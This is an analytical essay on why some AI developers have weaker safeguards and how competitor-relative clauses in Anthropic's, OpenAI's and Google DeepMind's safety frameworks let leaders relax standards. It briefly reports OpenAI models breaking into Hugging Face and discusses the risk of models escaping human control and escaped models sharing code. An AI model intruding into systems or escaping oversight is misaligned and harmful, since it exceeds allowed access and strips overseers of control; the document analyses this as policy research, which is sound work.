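Some founders care more about safety than others, and they choose companies and staff accordingly. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over differences about safety, and the company has had the best grade both when it was obscure and since it became famous. Shazeer, by contrast, told Wang that he wanted to advance the technology quickly rather than wait years for someone to solve every problem. In December 2023 he said the aim had always been to release something and let users decide what it was good for.

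If founders' aims matter most, a company should change when its leaders do, even if its fame stays the same. Character.AI is close to a test of this, because Shazeer and De Freitas left in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Futurism was still finding dangerous chatbots on the platform in late 2024, and the new managers restricted minors' chats only a year later, after a series of lawsuits and official inquiries. This suggests that scrutiny mattered more than the change of leaders, although the new managers may have needed more than a few months to clean up a platform with so many user-made chatbots.

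Founders' aims can also affect how visible their companies are. A founder who dislikes restrictions will prefer a company that few people watch, as Shazeer did. Obscure companies will then have more risk-takers, who won't become cautious just because reporters discover them. Musk's xAI, for example, stayed permissive even though it was highly visible.

### Who the customers are

A developer that sells to banks and hospitals has to answer questions from their security staff, who may read its safety documents more closely than any journalist. This may be why two little-known developers, Writer and AI21 Labs, did so well in Stanford's transparency index despite little pressure from the press.

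Mistral is a problem for this explanation because it also sells largely to businesses and governments, yet it did badly on both transparency and safety. European customers may care more about where their data goes and not depending on American companies than about tests for dangerous capabilities.

It would be useful to study a company that sells the same model to businesses and to the general public. If the business version came with more testing and better safeguards, the customers would be the reason, because the company is equally famous in both markets. Where business customers do make a developer careful, the displacement claim needs a small correction. These customers pay close attention to the company even though the public does not, and a count of newspaper articles will miss this.

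### Open weights

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer has less reason to build good ones. This could lead to weak safeguards at a well-known company as easily as at an obscure one.

A developer can release a model's weights and still test it carefully, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Before the August 2025 release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what someone with bad intentions could do with the weights, and published the results. Few trailing developers have described a comparable test. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee care, since xAI ran Grok's image editor on its own systems and could have restricted it at any time.

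To separate the effect of visibility from that of open release, one could compare obscure developers that keep their models closed with famous ones that do the same. If the obscure developers had equally good safeguards, open release would explain the apparent effect of visibility. Midjourney's word filter in 2022 is consistent with that explanation, but one image generator is weak evidence about tests for biological or cyber risks.

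### The law at home

Average scores barely differ by nationality among the six trailing developers in the safety index. The three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.74, while Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. Without this comparison, the effect of Chinese law could easily be mistaken for the effect of obscurity.

The grades for separate categories are more informative. For current harms, the Chinese companies got C-, C- and D-, compared with D-, F and F for Meta, xAI and Mistral. For risk assessment, all three Chinese companies got an F, and Meta and xAI did slightly better. This pattern roughly fits the laws the companies face, since Chinese regulators require tests of what a chatbot says to the public, while California and the EU ask large developers about catastrophic risks. It is not obvious how visibility would make a company better at one kind of safety and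 worse at another.

Researchers can use new laws to help separate the effects of legal duties and visibility, because a law changes companies' duties on a known date without changing how well known they are. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York's requirements for large developers take effect in January 2027. If Mistral published a full safety framework after the European deadline while the press continued to ignore the company, the law would be the likely cause. If companies improved only when reporters or officials began naming those that had missed the deadline, visibility would matter as well.

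### Haste to catch up

A trailing developer loses more from each month of delay, because its model may be outdated by the time the tests are finished. That would lead trailing developers to cut back on safety even under intense public scrutiny.

Google's conduct in the winter of 2022–23 suggests that commercial pressure can make a developer less cautious even when its visibility doesn't change. In December, Dean told staff that Google would move conservatively, but by February it had presented Bard. Google was just as famous in February, so visibility can't explain the change, but the threat to its search business can.

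Moonshot, by contrast, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a developer that cared only about catching up would not have done.

Comparing test periods with release dates could show how much haste matters. If a developer shortens its tests whenever a competitor is about to release a model, and lengthens them when none is, competition is causing the short tests. If tests stay short until reporters ask about them, the cause is a lack of scrutiny. Few companies publish when their testing began and ended, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison.

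### A fairer test

Most of the companies discussed here differ in several ways at once. A public testing body could isolate the effect of publicity by testing the models of all the little-known developers, publishing the results under the companies' names for a randomly chosen half, and keeping the rest private. Random selection would make the two groups fairly similar in money, founders, customers and home countries, much as the cut-off for press releases did for American workplaces. If the named companies' next models had better safeguards than those of the unnamed companies, publicity would have caused the difference.

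There may be only a few dozen suitable developers, so the experiment could detect a large effect but not a small one. Keeping results secret would also be hard to justify if they showed that users were at risk, though the testers could still warn the developer privately. The experiment would then compare private warnings with public exposure, which is close to what the displacement claim is about.

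## Do lax competitors loosen the standards of leading developers?

Competition has loosened leading developers' promises, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened the safeguards on their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them take competitors' weaker precautions into account, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally if necessary. Other leading companies influence these decisions most. Trailing developers matter mainly when they release a model with the same dangerous capabilities but fewer safeguards.

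### How the clauses work

If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a safety framework normally requires the company to block requests for that help before releasing the model. Some frameworks make an exception if a competitor has already released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. The company may then weaken its own safeguards, on the grounds that its model poses little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what already exists.

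In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such reasoning in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers think it is generally sensible to measure marginal risk, but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

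The exceptions spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed one only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any case where another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google had no such exception, but both companies added one in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked OpenAI's exception as soon as it appeared.

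Meta's 2025 framework classed a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies each had a model that could cause the catastrophe, neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its carelessness made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

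### What the three leaders allow now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its unconditional commitments include keeping its filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

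OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a more direct exception but attaches several conditions to it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) treats competitors' safeguards as one of several factors to weigh.

| Company | What competitors' weaker safeguards can help justify | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Going ahead with a model although the risk from the industry as a whole is high | A published comparison with competitors and an account of its efforts to get governments to act; approval by the board and an oversight trust if this argument plays a major role |
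| OpenAI | Lower safeguards for the dangerous capability in question | Rigorous confirmation of the facts, no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still stricter than the competitor's |
| Google DeepMind | Releasing a model that people could misuse; lower security against theft of the model | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable; for security, matching comparable models can be enough |

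OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor means little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. OpenAI's advisers can also consider the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are enough, and the framework doesn't attach the same conditions to that decision.

Google's exception covers misuse by people. Google does not list competitors' safeguards among the factors it considers when judging the release of a model that might act against its developer's wishes. This makes sense, because another company's unsafe model does not reduce the harm if Google loses control of its own.

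At least for biological weapons, a competitor's release can affect what a company has to do about a dangerous model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous. Google compares its model with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon assumes access only to the best models of 2023. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, the comparison is with the tools available in 2021. The framework's rule for accepting risk doesn't mention competitors. This may be because the EU's code of practice lets companies compare their security with that of open models but, according to Williams and colleagues, leaves it unclear whether they can do the same for other safeguards.

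Anthropic has also made promises that depend on competitors being careful or far behind. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research from Anthropic's staff or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If competitors have such models and all of them have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards before going ahead.

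A single careless company at the front releases Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic is then neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. A careless developer too far behind to build such a model soon affects neither promise.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026.

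Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for much stronger models on its own. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

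In its policy, Anthropic warns that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic didn't point to any trailing developer that had released a dangerous model, and it acknowledged that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost.

How long a leading developer can pause without falling behind depends on how close its competitors are. If Anthropic stopped and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would catch up in about three months. OpenAI is already level with Anthropic, so even a pause of a few weeks could put Anthropic behind OpenAI while leaving it well ahead of Moonshot. The pressure not to pause therefore comes mostly from other leaders, which had better safety grades than any trailing developer.

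OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pause pledges too. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors do, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time, and none offered to stop first.

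*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, reports that many outsiders who followed the policy change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. If the company best known for caution won't bind itself, its competitors will find it easier to refuse binding commitments too.

However, OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models and a continuing hold on its largest planned training run of that kind. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI acted after its models broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra,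 might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

This shows that a leader can accept delay and expense even while its competitors continue, at least after a serious failure of its own. But OpenAI released Astra in early September and was still working on a framework to codify its new practices at the end of that month, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The pause was a decision OpenAI could reverse, whereas Anthropic had abandoned a standing promise. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its competitor exception, and it is not known to have announced any.

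### Is the added risk really small?

The companies' argument is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a model without safeguards, a second such model may make little difference. Strict safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so a company may see little point in keeping them.

Williams and colleagues point out that this argument holds only if people with bad intentions know about the unsafe model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 20 people a year try to get an AI model's help with an attack, and a careless developer offers a suitable model. If all 20 know of it and can run it, the leader's safeguards stop nobody. If only five do, the leader's safeguards can still stop the other 15. So a leader has less reason to copy a careless competitor that few attackers know about. An attacker might also get more help from two models with different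 strengths than from either alone.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users. Suppose a safeguard cuts the number of people a chatbot seriously harms with bad medical advice from ten per million users a year to one. If a trailing developer with 5 million users drops the safeguard, 45 more people are seriously harmed each year. If a leader with 500 million users then does the same, that adds another 4,500.

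| | Trailing developer (5 million users) | Leader (500 million users) | Total harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 5 | 500 | 505 |
| Only the trailing developer drops it | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Both drop it | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 |

The trailing developer's decision harms 45 more people, while the leader's harms 4,500 more. The leader could truthfully say that its chatbot was no more dangerous per user than its competitor's, even though its decision caused 100 times as much extra harm. A company that checks only whether another product already carries the same risk will miss this difference in scale.

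The risk that at least one model escapes human control also grows with the number of models. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Even where the argument holds, a company needs to know how dangerous a competitor's model is and how well the competitor has protected it. Anthropic wasn't sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold when it released the model in May 2025, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. A competitor's model is usually harder to judge. For instance, a company that relied on Z.ai's documents might have concluded that GLM-5.2 had no protection against hijacking.

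Open weights make part of this easier, though they don't include any filters the developer runs on its own service. Companies also have a commercial reason to overrate their own safeguards and underrate everyone else's.

The clauses also compare models by broad levels of danger. A trailing developer's best model might barely reach a level that the leader's best model far exceeds. If the leader then relaxed its safeguards because both models had reached that level, it would be using a weaker model to justify less protection on a stronger one. OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI estimates that risk correctly.

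Small concessions can also accumulate. If each of ten successive decisions raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though every company can call its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could also fall suddenly if one careless company caused several others to lower theirs at once. Companies have some reason to hesitate, because a court may be less forgiving of a company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed it because of a competitor.

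### When one company's accident hurts all of them

Carelessness by other developers can also make leading developers want to raise standards. Jean Tirole's 1996 paper *A Theory of Collective Reputations* explains that members of a group share a reputation because outsiders have limited information about each member's past conduct and so judge the member partly by the group's record. Good behaviour benefits a member less when people distrust the group, so bad behaviour can persist long after those who started it have gone.

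If the public judges AI developers in this way, leaders have the most to lose from an accident at an obscure company. If the accident frightened customers enough to cut every developer's revenue by 2%, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion a year and Moonshot about $6 million, at the revenue levels reported in 2026. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to spend money on preventing an accident at another company.

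The American nuclear industry acted on this kind of shared interest. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which turned public opinion against every nuclear operator. Before the end of the year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies. The institute doesn't publish its grades for plants, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums. In 1987, regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant after finding staff asleep on duty. The institute pressed the owner's board to act, and senior executives left the following year.

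The nuclear institute had advantages that the chemical industry's unenforced code lacked. Every American nuclear operator belonged to it, and the government could close a plant. Federal law also made all operators contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeded its owner's insurance.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports research, recommends safety practices and helps members exchange information about threats. It doesn't inspect members' laboratories or fine members that fall short.

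Williams and colleagues found competitor-relative reasoning in the frameworks of six companies, the same six that were the Forum's members in 2024. In June 2025 the Forum warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help. A year later, Anthropic's and Google's policies still included the reasoning.

The Forum also leaves out most of the companies that a leader might want to police. Its founders limited membership to companies that develop the most advanced models and show a strong commitment to safety, which excludes trailing and careless developers. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not among the six. The Forum could help Anthropic learn about a danger at Google, but it has no authority over nonmembers such as Moonshot.

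Some members can influence outsiders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, including Chinese open-weight models. They could ask for safety test results before offering a model, much as the nuclear industry's insurer considers a plant's grade. A developer could still publish its weights elsewhere, but it would lose some of the business customers who prefer a large cloud provider.

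### Are the leaders protecting their market?

Leading developers benefit commercially if customers and governments think cheaper competitors are dangerous. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused leading developers of exploiting this after Dario Amodei called in September for leading laboratories to slow down. According to the article, Amodei published the appeal a day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. A Chinese researcher quoted in the article argued that compulsory tests and audits would raise costs, which established companies can absorb but newcomers can't. The article also quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI official, calling the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to protect itself.

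The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese companies, but others have raised similar concerns. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the American companies' warnings come as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Mistral told Axios that it was also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

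The economic part of the charge is sound, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small company. But a warning can benefit the company that makes it and still be true. For example, the British and American test results for Kimi K3 don't depend on Anthropic's motives.

The leaders' proposals are not all aimed at smaller companies either. Anthropic recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, and its promise to delay when it has a clear lead would hurt Anthropic more than anyone else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for stronger safety and security standards across the industry and presents OpenAI's own failure at Hugging Face as evidence of the need. A company trying only to make its competitors look dangerous would be unlikely to choose that example. Still, rules for the whole industry would make competitors share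 the burden of a problem exposed at OpenAI.

Leading developers treat other developers' weak safeguards both as a reason for governments to impose rules and as a possible reason to relax their own safeguards. Drawing both conclusions is harder to defend, because both can help a leading developer commercially but only the first makes the public safer.

The details of a leading developer's proposal are better evidence of its motives than its warnings are. A licence that costs every developer the same amount would protect large companies from small ones. If a leader instead campaigned for a levy on the largest companies to fund public testing of small developers' models, it would be paying to make its competitors safer, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect its market.
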